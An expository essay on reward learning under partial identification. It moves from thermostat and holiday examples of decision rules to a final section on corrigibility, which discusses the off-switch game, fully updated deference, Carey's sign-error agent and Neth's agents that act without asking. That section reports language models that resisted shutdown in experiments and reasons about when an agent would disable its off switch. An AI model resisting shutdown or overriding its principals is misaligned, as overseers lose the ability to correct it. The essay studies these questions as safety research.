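Sometimes the quantity being estimated never changes, but the observer doesn't know how reliable each piece of evidence is. Suppose half of a man's thermostat settings are 19 degrees and half are 21. His assistant believes each setting is the temperature he likes plus a random error. The typical error is 1 degree on days when he sets the thermostat carefully and 2 degrees on days when he sets it carelessly, but the assistant doesn't know which days were which.

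The standard method weights each reading by one over the square of its typical error, so a careful setting counts four times as much as a careless one. The best estimate is (4 × 21 + 19)/5 = 20.6 degrees if he was careful when he chose 21 and careless when he chose 19, and 19.4 degrees if it was the other way round. An assistant that updates separately on each possible pattern of care will become certain of some temperature under every pattern, and these temperatures cover the whole range from 19.4 to 20.6.

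Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang (2025), in *Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information*, study an agent who is unsure how precise her sources are. They prove that unlimited evidence leaves her with a set of beliefs, each assigning probability one to a different value, and that these values fill an interval. If she judges each estimate by its worst case, the one she settles on is almost always wrong, and even slight ambiguity about precision can cause large errors.

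But this ambiguity comes from the method of updating, not from a limit on what can be learned from the data. The method allows for the possibility that the man was careful on exactly the days when he chose 21, however unlikely that is. Cheng points out that if errors average out to zero, the plain average of the evidence converges to the true value, here 20 degrees, whatever the pattern of precision. An assistant using the average would need no new kind of data. One that kept updating on every pattern could narrow the range if it learned how careful he was each day, for example from how long he stood at the thermostat.

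Averaging works only if the errors don't lean in one direction. If the man always sets the thermostat a little higher than he likes because his wife feels the cold, the assistant can't learn how much higher by observing more settings. It would need a separate check, such as asking him whether he is comfortable when he is alone in a room at a known temperature.

The same uncertainty can stop people from agreeing. Economists have long had theorems showing that people who see the same endless stream of evidence will eventually agree. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) note that these theorems assume everyone knows how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, they show that the conclusion is fragile without that assumption.

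An observer who sees only what people do faces a further problem, because people copy each other. *Learning about Informativeness* (2024) studies people who act one after another, each relying on a private signal and on what earlier people did. If they all choose the same restaurant, the guidebook they consulted may be good, or they may be following the first few diners. The paper finds that an outside observer is not guaranteed to learn whether the guidebook is good, even after watching endless choices. Disagreement that never ends makes learning possible. If the observer could also see the private signals, here what each diner read, they would eventually learn how informative the source is.

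### Ties between wrong hypotheses

Ambiguity can also last because every hypothesis is wrong and none is clearly the best. In the earlier example, a person believes that one or two of the three balls in an urn are white. Somebody could secretly arrange the draws to alternate between white and red. Each white draw would then double the odds in favour of two white balls, and the next red draw would halve them. After every second draw, the two priors would be back where they began, with the probability of white at 1/2 under one and 7/12 under the other. Marinacci and Massari show that the same thing happens, less regularly, when the draws are random and half the balls are white. The numbers of white and red draws keep becoming equal, and each time the priors return to their starting points.

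A person's choices can produce a tie like this. Suppose a woman alternates between coffee and tea because she likes variety. An observer who assumes that she prefers one and chooses it two-thirds of the time will never settle on which, however many of her choices are recorded. Asking her why she switches might reveal the explanation that the observer left out. If new evidence only favoured one of the two wrong hypotheses, it would end the ambiguity but leave the observer confident in a false conclusion.

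Exact ties are rare when an observer considers a few simple hypotheses. If the urn had 51% white balls rather than 50%, every prior would eventually lead to two-thirds. But Marinacci and Massari are reluctant to conclude that ambiguity usually fades in practice. Economists have proposed several models of stock returns, and decades of data have not shown which is closest to the truth.

A richer set of hypotheses can also break ties. Massari and Newton (2020), in *When does ambiguity fade away?*, let the share of white balls be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose one prior treats every share as equally likely and predicts white with probability 50%, while another strongly favours high shares and predicts white with probability 90%. After 1,000 draws that alternate in colour, their predictions are 50% and 50.4%. Massari and Newton prove that ambiguity must fade like this in a broad class of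 models, even if the observed frequency never converges, because the predictions from all the priors track that frequency.

Their theorem requires that a single hypothesis always fits the data best. The share of white balls meets this requirement, since each share implies a different frequency of white draws, but reward functions do not, because many of them imply the same policy. An observer of the gym member who considered more reward functions would be more likely to include the true one, but would also include more that fit her behaviour equally well.

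## How should an agent act on a set of possible objectives?

An assistant may have to act before it knows which reward function is right, and sometimes it will never know. Often this does no harm, because the same action is best under every reward in the identified set. The gym member's true and shaped rewards differ in what they imply she enjoys, but her best plan under both is to go to the gym and stay there. An assistant that only has to plan her usual week can use either.

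### Predictions that hold for every reward

In other cases the assistant needs only a prediction of what a person would do if something changed, which economists call a counterfactual. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found necessary and sufficient conditions for every reward that fits the past behaviour to give the same counterfactual. They applied these conditions to firms deciding whether to enter or leave a market and to farmers deciding how to use their land, and in both cases found that the data identify some counterfactuals but not others.

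Suppose, for example, that the gym member chooses by softmax with σ = 1, and the gym introduces a fee that lowers her reward by 0.5 units for every step she stays there. Both candidate rewards for staying fall by 0.5, so they still differ by the same potential shaping and still predict the same behaviour. She will leave home 57% of the time, down from 67%, and stay at the gym 69% of the time, down from 84%. To predict this change, the assistant has to know how much the fee matters to her, but not whether she likes the gym or likes setting off for it.

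Now suppose a new train makes the journey so smooth that she no longer has any feelings about it, and the reward for leaving either place becomes zero. Under the true reward, nothing changes, because she never cared about the journey. Under the shaped reward, all four rewards become zero, so she will choose each action half the time. We can't tell from her past behaviour which prediction is right.

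The assistant can then work with a range of predictions. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* that when the outcome is a single number, such as the average benefit of a new policy, its possible values form an interval. They also show how to calculate the two ends. If the whole interval is above zero, a government can adopt the policy without knowing anyone's exact reward function.

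### Four holidays and two rewards

Decisions are harder when the possible rewards favour different actions. For example, a man has always spent his holidays in the same village, which has good hill walks and a good restaurant. This year the village is full, so his assistant has to book somewhere else, but it can't tell from his past trips whether he goes for the walks (R1) or the food (R2).

| Action | Payoff under R1 | Payoff under R2 | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
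|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: mountain hut | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| b: city with good restaurants | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| c: market town, quiet hotel | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| d: market town, noisy hotel | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The assistant can start by removing d. One action dominates another if it is at least as good under every reward in the set and better under at least one. The quiet hotel is better than the noisy one whether the man cares about walks or food, so c dominates d. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report that almost all researchers agree on this step, provided that finding the dominated actions requires no resources.

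The best next action depends on which of the possible objectives is the true one. Each of the three remaining holidays is better than the others in some respect, and the man's past trips don't show which respect matters. In the first paper to connect partial identification to decision theory, published in 2000, Manski made the general point that partial identification leaves the decision maker facing ambiguity, often with no way to work out which action is best.

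Decision theorists have three main rules for this situation. Write R(x) for the payoff of action x under reward R.

- Maximin: choose the x with the highest value of min over R of R(x).
- Minimax regret: choose the x with the lowest value of max over R of [best available payoff under R − R(x)].
- Expected reward: give each R a probability P(R), and choose the x with the highest value of Σ P(R) R(x).

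Under maximin, the assistant books the town, because the town's lowest payoff is 5 and the lowest payoff for both the hut and the city is 0. Under minimax regret, it compares the most the man could lose by not having the best holiday for him. He loses 8 if he loves food and gets the hut, 10 if he loves walking and gets the city, and at most 4 if he gets the town, so the assistant again books the town.

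If the assistant maximizes expected reward, its choice depends on the probability p that he goes for the walks. The expected reward is 10p for the hut, 8(1 − p) for the city and 5 + p for the town. The assistant books the city if p is below 1/3, the town if p is between 1/3 and 5/9, and the hut if p is above 5/9.

### Objections to the three rules

To calculate expected reward, the assistant needs a probability, p, that it cannot learn from the man's behaviour. An assistant that starts with p at 0.3 books the city, while one that starts with p at 0.6 books the hut. Dominitz and Manski object that there is often little credible basis for choosing such probabilities. Still, the assistant may know something useful about other people's holidays, and refusing to use any probabilities would waste that knowledge.

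Manski mentions a compromise, which is to use lower and upper probabilities. If the assistant is confident only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the town is best at every value in that range. If p could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, none of the holidays is best at every value, but the assistant can compare their lowest expected rewards, which are 2 for the hut, 2.4 for the city and 5.2 for the town.

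Maximin is very pessimistic, as Savage complained in 1951 when he reviewed the book in which the statistician Abraham Wald studied it. Suppose a lakeside lodge would be worth 1,000 to the man if he loves walking and 4.9 if he loves food. An assistant using maximin would still book the town, because the town's lowest payoff is 5 and the lodge's is 4.9. Savage suggested minimax regret instead, which would lead the assistant to book the lodge.

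But minimax regret can make the choice between two options depend on a third that the assistant doesn't choose. Suppose a gourmet cruise becomes available, worth 16 if the man loves food and −5 if he loves walking. If he loves food, the hut, the city and the town now fall short of the best holiday by 16, 8 and 11. If he loves walking, the cruise falls short by 15. The largest regrets are 16 for the hut, 10 for the city, 11 for the town and 15 for the cruise, so the assistant switches from the town to the city, though neither place has changed. One could reply that regret is supposed to depend on what was available, but it is odd that adding an option the assistant rejects changes its choice between two others.

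Choosing at random can also reduce the largest expected regret, as Manski notes. Suppose only the hut and the city are available, with largest regrets of 8 and 10. If the assistant books the hut with probability 5/9 and the city otherwise, its expected regret is about 4.4 whichever reward is true. But this is an average, and the man will go to only one of the two places, where he may still lose 8 or 10. Randomising makes more sense for a health service that can divide many patients between two treatments than for an assistant booking one man's holiday.

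Both maximin and minimax regret also give great weight to extreme possibilities. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of how economists choose policies from data, notes that the worst case in a minimax proof is often a degenerate probability distribution that would be implausible in many real settings. Opocher suggests that researchers could recalculate the worst case using only the distributions still possible given the data. This would help when the data rule out the extreme case, but not when it is observationally equivalent to an ordinary one.

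### Why the scale of the rewards matters

Suppose we multiply every payoff under R2 by ten. As Amin and Singh noted, such a change never affects a perfectly rational person's choices. But if the man loves food, he would now lose 80 at the hut and 30 in the town. The largest regrets become 80 for the hut, 10 for the city and 30 for the town, so an assistant using minimax regret books the city.

Expected reward has the same problem. At even odds, the assistant originally preferred the town, which had an expected reward of 5.5. After the change, the city has an expected reward of 40 and the town 28, so the assistant prefers the city.

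Maximin still picks the town in this case, but a different change can alter its choice. Subtracting 10 from every payoff under R2 leaves the man's predicted behaviour the same, but the lowest payoffs become −10 for the hut, −2 for the city and −5 for the town, so the assistant books the city. The subtraction does not affect minimax regret or the ranking by expected reward, because it lowers every action's payoff under R2 equally. Potential shaping likewise adds the same amount to every plan from a given starting point, so it can change the maximin choice without affecting the other two. Only dominance is unaffected by both kinds of change, because it never compares payoffs under different rewards.

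To use minimax regret or expected reward, the assistant therefore has to decide how a missed walk under R1 compares with a missed dinner under R2. This is harder than comparing two people, because at least one of R1 and R2 describes someone who doesn't exist. Any common scale is a further assumption, and each available scale has a weakness.

The randomness in a person's choices, measured by the softmax noise σ, could provide a unit for comparing R1 and R2 only if σ were the same under both. It may not be, since someone who loves food may choose less carefully than someone who loves walking.

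Another approach is to limit the size of the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require every single-step reward to lie between 0 and 1. If a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits one reward function, it also fits any larger copy that stays within the limits, and the larger copy gives larger regrets. A worst-case calculation therefore treats each hypothesis as if the person cared as much as the limits allow. This assumes that the most someone could care about a single step is the same whatever they care about.

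The assistant could also rescale each reward so that the worst holiday is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. The hut is then worth 1 under R1 and 0 under R2, the city 0 and 1, and the town 0.6 and 0.625. The town's largest regret, 0.4, is the smallest of the three, so the assistant books the town. But this scale depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a tour that always gives its guests food poisoning, worth 0 under R1 and −92 under R2. Payoffs under R2 now run from −92 to 8, so the difference between the hut and the city shrinks from 1 to 0.08. The hut's largest regret is now 0.08 and the town's is still 0.4, so adding a tour that nobody would choose makes the assistant switch from the town to the hut.

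Money is the most familiar common unit. Opocher suggests thinking of regret as the compensation a policymaker would owe people for a wrong decision, so that the largest regret is the most compensation the policymaker could owe, but accepts that some losses have no price. Even when a loss has a price, the value of a dollar may differ between hypotheses, as it did between the explanations of Mr Smith's bets.

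### Choosing a reward for a particular use

Most programs that learn rewards don't apply any of these rules. According to Lazzati and Metelli, such programs pick a more or less arbitrary member of the identified set and act as if it were true. This is fine when every member leads to the same action, but otherwise the program can choose a very bad action without giving any warning.

Lazzati and Metelli start instead from how the reward will be used. For each use, they define a loss that measures how badly things would go if the assistant chose x and the true reward were r. The loss is regret when the assistant is making a plan and the size of the error when it is making a prediction. The assistant then chooses the x whose largest loss across the identified set is smallest. The size of this worst-case loss shows whether the evidence is good enough for that use.

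The first version of Lazzati and Metelli's *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) gives an example. A driver who is late goes 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. He may always drive fast, or he may break the limit only when he is late. An observer predicting his speed on a day when he isn't late could be wrong by 50 km/h if they guess 50 or 100, but by at most 25 if they guess 75.

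The reward that predicts 75 is not in the identified set, because both rewards that fit the driver's behaviour predict other speeds. By this measure, the observer therefore does best with a reward that is certainly false. This choice is reasonable if the harm from an error grows steadily with its size. But a pedestrian deciding whether to cross would learn more from being told that the car will be doing either 50 or 100.

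How much this approach helps depends on the loss. If the loss behaves like a distance, meaning it is the same in both directions and no detour is shorter than the direct route, the method can at most halve the largest error, as it does for the driver. For planning, the improvement can be much greater. Suppose plan x is best only under R1, plan z is best only under R2, and plan y is among the best under both. An assistant that settles on R1 might pick x and do as badly as possible if R2 is true. One that considers both rewards will pick y and lose nothing. Lazzati and Metelli prove that there are planning problems where the robust choice has no loss, while planning for an arbitrary reward from the set risks the largest possible loss.

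They also tested the method on a simulated driver called Alice, who passes balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road. The task was to estimate how much more she would like always steering right than always steering left. Her true rewards for the three objects, which the program didn't know, were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, which made steering right better by 0.39. The program had one demonstration and five comparisons, and the rewards that fitted them gave differences anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. It chose the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

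The midpoint was close to the truth here, but the range includes negative numbers, so the six pieces of evidence did not show which way Alice would rather steer. Lazzati and Metelli say that when the largest loss is too big, researchers must collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. Researchers could also make stronger assumptions about how Alice behaves. This would shrink the calculated loss, but if the assumptions are false, they would add an error that researchers can't calculate.

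An assistant may need a different reward for each use. The reward that gives the best worst-case prediction of Alice's speed may work poorly for planning her route. If the assistant uses a single reward for both, its worst-case loss on each task will be at least as large as with the reward chosen for that task, and often larger.

### Deciding before or after seeing the evidence

An assistant that uses a set of priors must decide when to look for the worst case. It can choose a plan before the evidence arrives, judging each plan as a whole by the prior under which it does worst. Or it can wait for the evidence, update every prior, and judge each action by the updated prior under which it does worst. The two methods lead to the same action when there is only one prior, but they can lead to different actions when there are several.

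Lim shows this with the government from the last section, whose priors all imply that a policy's average effect at home is zero. Under each prior, the expected effect at home is therefore t if the trial effect was 2 and −t if it was −2, for some number t between 1 and 3. A study will report the trial effect correctly with probability p, which is at least one half. The loss from approving the policy is minus its effect, and the loss from rejecting it is zero.

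Suppose the government must commit to approving or rejecting the policy before it sees the study's results. The expected effect of approving is zero under every prior, so the largest expected loss is also zero, and approving is as good as rejecting.

Now suppose the government judges approval separately for each result. After a favourable report, the expected effect is (2p − 1)t. The worst prior has t = 1, which gives a loss of −(2p − 1), or in other words a gain. After an unfavourable report, the expected effect is −(2p − 1)t. The worst prior now has t = 3, which gives a loss of 3(2p − 1). The two reports are equally likely, so the average of these worst-case losses is

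½ × [3(2p − 1) − (2p − 1)] = 2p − 1.

This is 0, as before, if the study is no better than a coin toss, 0.5 if it is right 75% of the time, and 1 if it is always right. Always approving now looks worse than always rejecting, and the gap grows as the study becomes more accurate. A government that approves when the two options tie would therefore switch from approving to rejecting.

The loss has risen because the calculation uses t = 1 after good news and t = 3 after bad news. No single prior contains both numbers, and together they imply that the policy would do harm on average, which the government had ruled out from the start.

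Lim proves that when all the priors make the same predictions about the data, waiting for the evidence preserves the original beliefs if and only if two conditions hold. The priors must agree on the probability of everything the data could reveal, and the opinions they allow within one identified set must not restrict those they allow within another. The government's priors break the second condition, because an expected effect of 3 after a good trial requires an expected effect of −3 after a bad one. The full set of priors that Giacomini and Kitagawa use satisfies both conditions. So does a set that allows limited departures from a chosen prior, as long as the limits apply separately within each identified set.

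An assistant could easily break the second condition, for example by assuming that a person's statements about what they want are too strong as often as they are too weak, so the errors cancel out on average. Lim would advise this assistant to choose its plan before hearing the statements.

Planning ahead has its own disadvantages. The best plan may require an action that the assistant would no longer choose once it has seen the evidence, and good plans are usually harder to calculate. Opocher adds that a guarantee made in advance applies to the average over all the samples researchers might have drawn, so a policymaker cannot learn from it how good the recommendation from the actual sample is.

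Lim's example also works only if the government has to ignore the study. If the government could act on the result, both methods would lead it to approve after a favourable report and reject after an unfavourable one.

### When the set rules out almost nothing

All these rules become less useful as the identified set grows. Dominitz and Manski give the example of a US election poll from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions about those who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. An analyst who wanted the smallest worst-case error would predict about 50% with or without the poll, and the poll would reduce the largest possible error only from 50 points to 49.

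Pollsters avoid this by assuming that answers are missing at random among people with similar characteristics, which Dominitz and Manski do not find credible. They prefer a weaker assumption, such as that non-respondents' support for Trump was within 10 points of respondents'. Under that assumption, his total support was between about 45% and 64%. To conclude that he had a majority, the analyst would have to assume that non-respondents' support was at most about 4 points lower than respondents'. Past elections give some idea of how far polls go wrong, but only if the next election resembles them. Dominitz and Manski suggest following up people who did not respond and comparing their answers with the election results.

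The same thing happens with rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's bound, under which every policy risks at least half of the largest possible regret, applies to an assistant that has ruled out nothing. But even an assistant that knows much more can get little help from worst-case rules. Suppose it knows the gym member's softmax policy exactly, with σ = 1, and is unsure only which potential shaping of her reward is true. It can move her from home to the gym in an instant, which would save her the journey if she likes the gym but deprive her of it if she likes setting off.

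| Limit on each reward | Largest regret if it moves her | Largest regret if it leaves her at home |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Between −10 and 10 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| None | Unlimited | Unlimited |

With the tightest limit, minimax regret clearly favours moving her. The looser limit is just wide enough to include the shaped reward from earlier. Under it, minimax regret still favours moving her, but either choice could be a large mistake. With no limit, it doesn't favour either choice. The assistant's decision depends almost entirely on how strongly it thinks she could feel about a single step, which her behaviour doesn't show.

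The set can also be too small. An assistant that never considers the possibility that she enjoys the journey will think moving her is obviously right. Dominitz and Manski call this unsupported confidence "incredible certitude", and they call the opposite mistake, ignoring credible information, nihilism. Applying maximin or minimax regret is only computation once the possibilities are fixed, so they think intelligence in decision making consists mainly of avoiding these two mistakes.

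For this reason they doubt that current kinds of AI system will handle missing data better than people do. In the published research they reviewed, machine learning programs usually filled gaps by assuming that data were missing at random, and they found none that used weaker assumptions and reported a range. Some machine learning researchers, including Lazzati and Metelli, do reason about whole identified sets, but for rewards rather than missing data.

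Dominitz and Manski are right that greater computing power can't extract information that a poll doesn't contain. But people don't have that information either, and a capable AI system could look for it elsewhere, such as by interviewing thousands of the people who never answered. Dominitz and Manski also allow that a different form of AI might one day find a way to choose under uncertainty that no human would think of.

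## Does lasting ambiguity keep an agent open to correction?

An assistant that is unsure what someone wants can ask before acting and let the person stop it. Developers would like to rely on this because they expect to make mistakes about the objective and need a way to correct them. Some researchers hope that an agent that stays uncertain about human objectives will always have a reason to accept correction. Partial identification might seem to guarantee such a reason, since it leaves some permanent uncertainty.

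### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises the hope that ambiguity about human objectives keeps an agent open to correction. In the game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off; or defer, by announcing the act and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

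Suppose an assistant is about to rent a flat above the gym for the gym member. If she enjoys being at the gym, the flat is worth 10 to her. If she enjoys setting off for the gym, it is worth −6, because she would lose the journey. The assistant thinks the two are equally likely, but she knows which she enjoys and will approve the flat only if it is good for her.

| Option | If she enjoys the gym | If she enjoys the journey | Average |
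|---|---|---|---|
| Rent the flat at once | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Asking is worth 3 more than renting at once, because it has a one-in-two chance of preventing a loss of 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never expects to lose by deferring to someone who allows an act exactly when it benefits her. If the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad for her, it expects to gain. They compare this to the standard result that a rational decision maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing.

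The advantage of asking shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the gym member gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 5 − 8ε, which is better than renting at once only if ε is below 37.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch, because it has little doubt about what to do and a toddler pressing the switch would be poor evidence that it was driving badly.

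### When both objectives predict the same answer

Now suppose the gym member would approve the flat whichever objective is true. She has never lived near a gym, and she is thinking of the time she would save without realising that she might miss the journey. Asking then leads to the flat in both cases, so it is worth 2, the same as renting at once. If she would refuse in both cases because she hates moving, asking is worth 0. If she would approve with probability q in both cases, asking is worth 2q, which is never more than 2. The assistant is as uncertain as before, but its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to ask.

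A formula from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why. If the robot's beliefs about the worth of the act follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

advantage of deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × C,

where S is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the act rises with its worth, and C is the chance that she overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. Greater uncertainty means a larger σ², which strengthens the reason to defer if S is positive. But if her answer doesn't depend on the worth of the act, S is zero and no amount of uncertainty can make deferring better. Deference therefore needs uncertainty that the person's response can reduce. An agent that can learn nothing more about its reward function behaves as if the average of the possible rewards were the known truth. For the flat that average is 2, so the assistant rents it.

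Asking the person would resolve many of the ambiguities in earlier sections. The gym member's true and shaped rewards both fit everything she did on the old road, but if she knows what she enjoys, her answer about the flat will show which is right. Ambiguity remains only when the assistant cannot infer her interests from her answer. She may not know what she would enjoy, or the assistant may not know how her answers relate to her wants. For example, if one of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs described her, refusing the flat would be a sign that she would like it.

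Indecision can also make a person's answers less useful. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that someone who must choose between options she can't rank may choose differently on different days. A robot that assumes she has complete preferences will treat this inconsistency as error, which weakens its reason to defer to her.

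Other ambiguity lasts but doesn't affect the agent's decision. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a robot learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto by seeing which recipes she prefers. If she makes no errors, her choices reveal only how she ranks the recipes, but the robot needs only that ranking to decide whether to replace her usual recipe with a new one, so it has no reason to ask her.

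The same paper confirms that uncertainty is often necessary for deference. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty about her utility never defers to her. If asking has a downside, such a robot doesn't defer even to a perfectly rational person. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred.

### Fully updated deference

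Uncertainty that a person's answers can reduce runs out, which is a different weakness. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem and records an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game.

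In its example, an AI thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch, which is good evidence that people don't want blue paperclips. If the AI had to guess between the other two, it might do better to let itself be switched off, since people would then pursue whatever they really want. But if it expects that it can later learn which of the two they want, it has a reason to resist now so that it can find out and make that.

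Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this limitation. In their game the person is the only source of information, and they accept that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose the gym member gives the wrong answer one time in ten, so that asking is worth 4.2. If the assistant could learn for certain what she enjoys from her heart rate on the way to the gym, ignoring her answer would be worth 5. Even if her answers were always right, but asking reduced the payoff by 0.1, the assistant would stop asking once it was about 98.3% sure that she would like the flat.

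Russell replies that the paperclip AI is certain of something absurd, which could happen only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every sensible objective. He adds that an AI whose objective was wrong by 0.1% would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. On this view, an agent that has learned what people want would resist being switched off only when switching it off would be bad for them. Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule anyone now knows how to write would settle on an objective far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that did what people wanted, but they still could not switch it off.

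Partial identification strengthens Yudkowsky's side of this argument. Russell's reply works if the agent gives the true objective some probability and evidence then leads the agent to it. But if nothing the assistant can observe distinguishes the two objectives, its probability for each will stay at 1/2, and it will rent the flat even if she is the woman who will miss the journey. As Yudkowsky says, an agent stops exploring when it expects no further evidence that could resolve its doubts, which may be long before it is certain. Permanent ambiguity can therefore make an agent stop deferring sooner.

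The assistant might still accept being switched off if it trusted people to choose better afterwards. But people can do better than the assistant's best guess only if what they do depends on which objective is true. If the gym member would stay in her old flat whichever objective is true, the assistant can achieve the same result by not renting the new one, without giving up control. Designers therefore still need to find a learning method that would give the right answer with unlimited data, even if the assistant is uncertain about the objective.

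### Wrong starting assumptions

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programming error makes an agent rule out the truth from the start. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, an unknown number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe plan is worth 1, while a risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. One agent in ten has a sign error and believes the risky plan is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

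The faulty agent is still uncertain about θ, but it thinks the risky plan is better in both cases, so no instruction will change its choice. It loses 50 in 5% of all games, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no game yields more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it.

Carey then considers an agent with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told. The person can order the safe plan first and a shutdown second. A working agent obeys the first order and gets 1, while a faulty agent ignores it but obeys the second and gets 0, so the average is 0.9. But if the faulty agent can avoid the situations in which the button works, it will. A large reward for shutting down makes even working agents shut down. A reward exactly equal to what the agent would lose by shutting down makes it indifferent, so it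 will avoid the button for any trivial gain. Carey concludes that safety should rest on something like one small module that engineers can verify, because they are unlikely to get an entire prior and reward function right.

### Agents that do not want to ask

Even an agent with a sensible prior may not stay open to correction. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If her answer has a probability ε of being misleading, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better to book without asking when ε is above about 1.2%.

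This is reasonable if Rob has good grounds for expecting Alice to like the hotel. But people want an off switch partly because they might have given Rob a bad prior, and the same reasoning would then lead Rob to ignore a correct refusal. An agent can still welcome information from a person without being willing to obey her. At ε = 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said, so hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, while doing as she says is worth slightly less.

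Neth adds that some agents may not want the information. The theorem that free evidence never hurts assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is too hard to compute in many large problems, and an agent that doubts its own updating can sometimes rationally refuse free evidence. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) changes the original game in another way, by letting the agent and the person each know things the other doesn't. The agent can then do best by not deferring, even when the person is perfectly rational.

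### A range of probabilities

Suppose the assistant allows any probability p from 0.2 to 0.8 that the gym member enjoys being at the gym, instead of a single probability of 1/2. Renting the flat immediately is then worth 16p − 6.

| Option | Lowest expected worth | Highest expected worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rent the flat at once | −2.8 | 6.8 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, if she would approve only a flat she would like | 2 | 8 |
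| Ask at a cost of 0.1, if she would approve either way | −2.9 | 6.7 |

If her answer depends on what she would like, asking is better than both alternatives at every value of p, so ambiguity does not weaken the case for asking. But if she would approve either way, a cost of 0.1 makes asking worse than renting at once at every value of p.

The remaining choice, between renting and switching off, depends on the decision rule. Under maximin, the agent switches off, because 0 is better than −2.8. A rule that excludes an option only if it is worse under every prior permits both, since renting is better when p is 0.8 and switching off is better when p is 0.2.

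Under maximin, the assistant switches off out of caution rather than obedience, so it would do so even if the woman wanted it to carry on. If she had already given up her old flat, so that stopping would mean a loss of 4 for her whichever objective was true, maximin would favour going ahead. Asking the assistant to stop would not change this if she would have asked under either objective. The more permissive rule would allow the assistant to stop but not require it to.

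Maximin can even give the assistant a reason to avoid her answer. Suppose the assistant is sure that p is 1/2, but doesn't know how her answers relate to her interests. It thinks the chance that she answers in line with them is between 0.2 and 0.8, and that otherwise she says the opposite. Before asking, it values renting at 2. After either answer, the chance that she would like the flat could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Renting could then be worth as little as −2.8, so the assistant would switch off. It can foresee that asking would replace an expected 2 with 0, so it would rather not ask. Neth mentions this link between aversion to ambiguity and aversion to information as a reason to doubt that agents of this type will defer.

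### Gaps in the agent's own ranking

If an assistant can't tell whether renting is better than switching off, its ranking of the options is incomplete. How this affects shutdown depends on why the ranking is incomplete.

| Source of the gap | Effect of more evidence of the same kind | Attitude to shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent has yet to learn | Closes the gap | Reason to accept it while the person's response is informative |
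| Partial identification | Leaves the gap open | Depends on the decision rule |
| Preferences that designers trained into the agent | Leaves the gap open | No reason to pay to prevent it |

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, relies partly on the first of these. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, so an agent that cares about people should usually comply. Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Instructing the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated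 the resistance in three leading models. At least some of the resistance may therefore have come from doubt about what the user wanted, which a clearer instruction could remove.

If people would make the same request under either objective, the request does not help the agent tell which objective they have. The agent might still comply because it cares about obeying. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The agent's preference for obeying would have to come from training, since uncertainty about what people want does not produce it.

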